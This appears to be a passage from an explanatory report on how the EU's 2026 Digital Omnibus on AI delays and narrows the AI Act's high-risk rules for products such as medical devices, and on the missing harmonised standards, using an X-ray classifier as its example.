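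The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its recitals explain that the original timetable would have brought all the Act's rules into application by 2 August 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that these products include medical devices.

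According to Legal 500, the Act will also exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with extra rules for systems that public authorities use. An X-ray classifier that a company starts selling in 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, although existing medical device laws would still apply.

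The duty may also become narrower for some products, because the 2026 regulation allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

Manufacturers also lack an agreed way to demonstrate compliance. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows harmonised standards, technical standards the EU has officially recognised. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. The others were still in development, so manufacturers had no harmonised standard for how strong a bias field an X-ray classifier should withstand.
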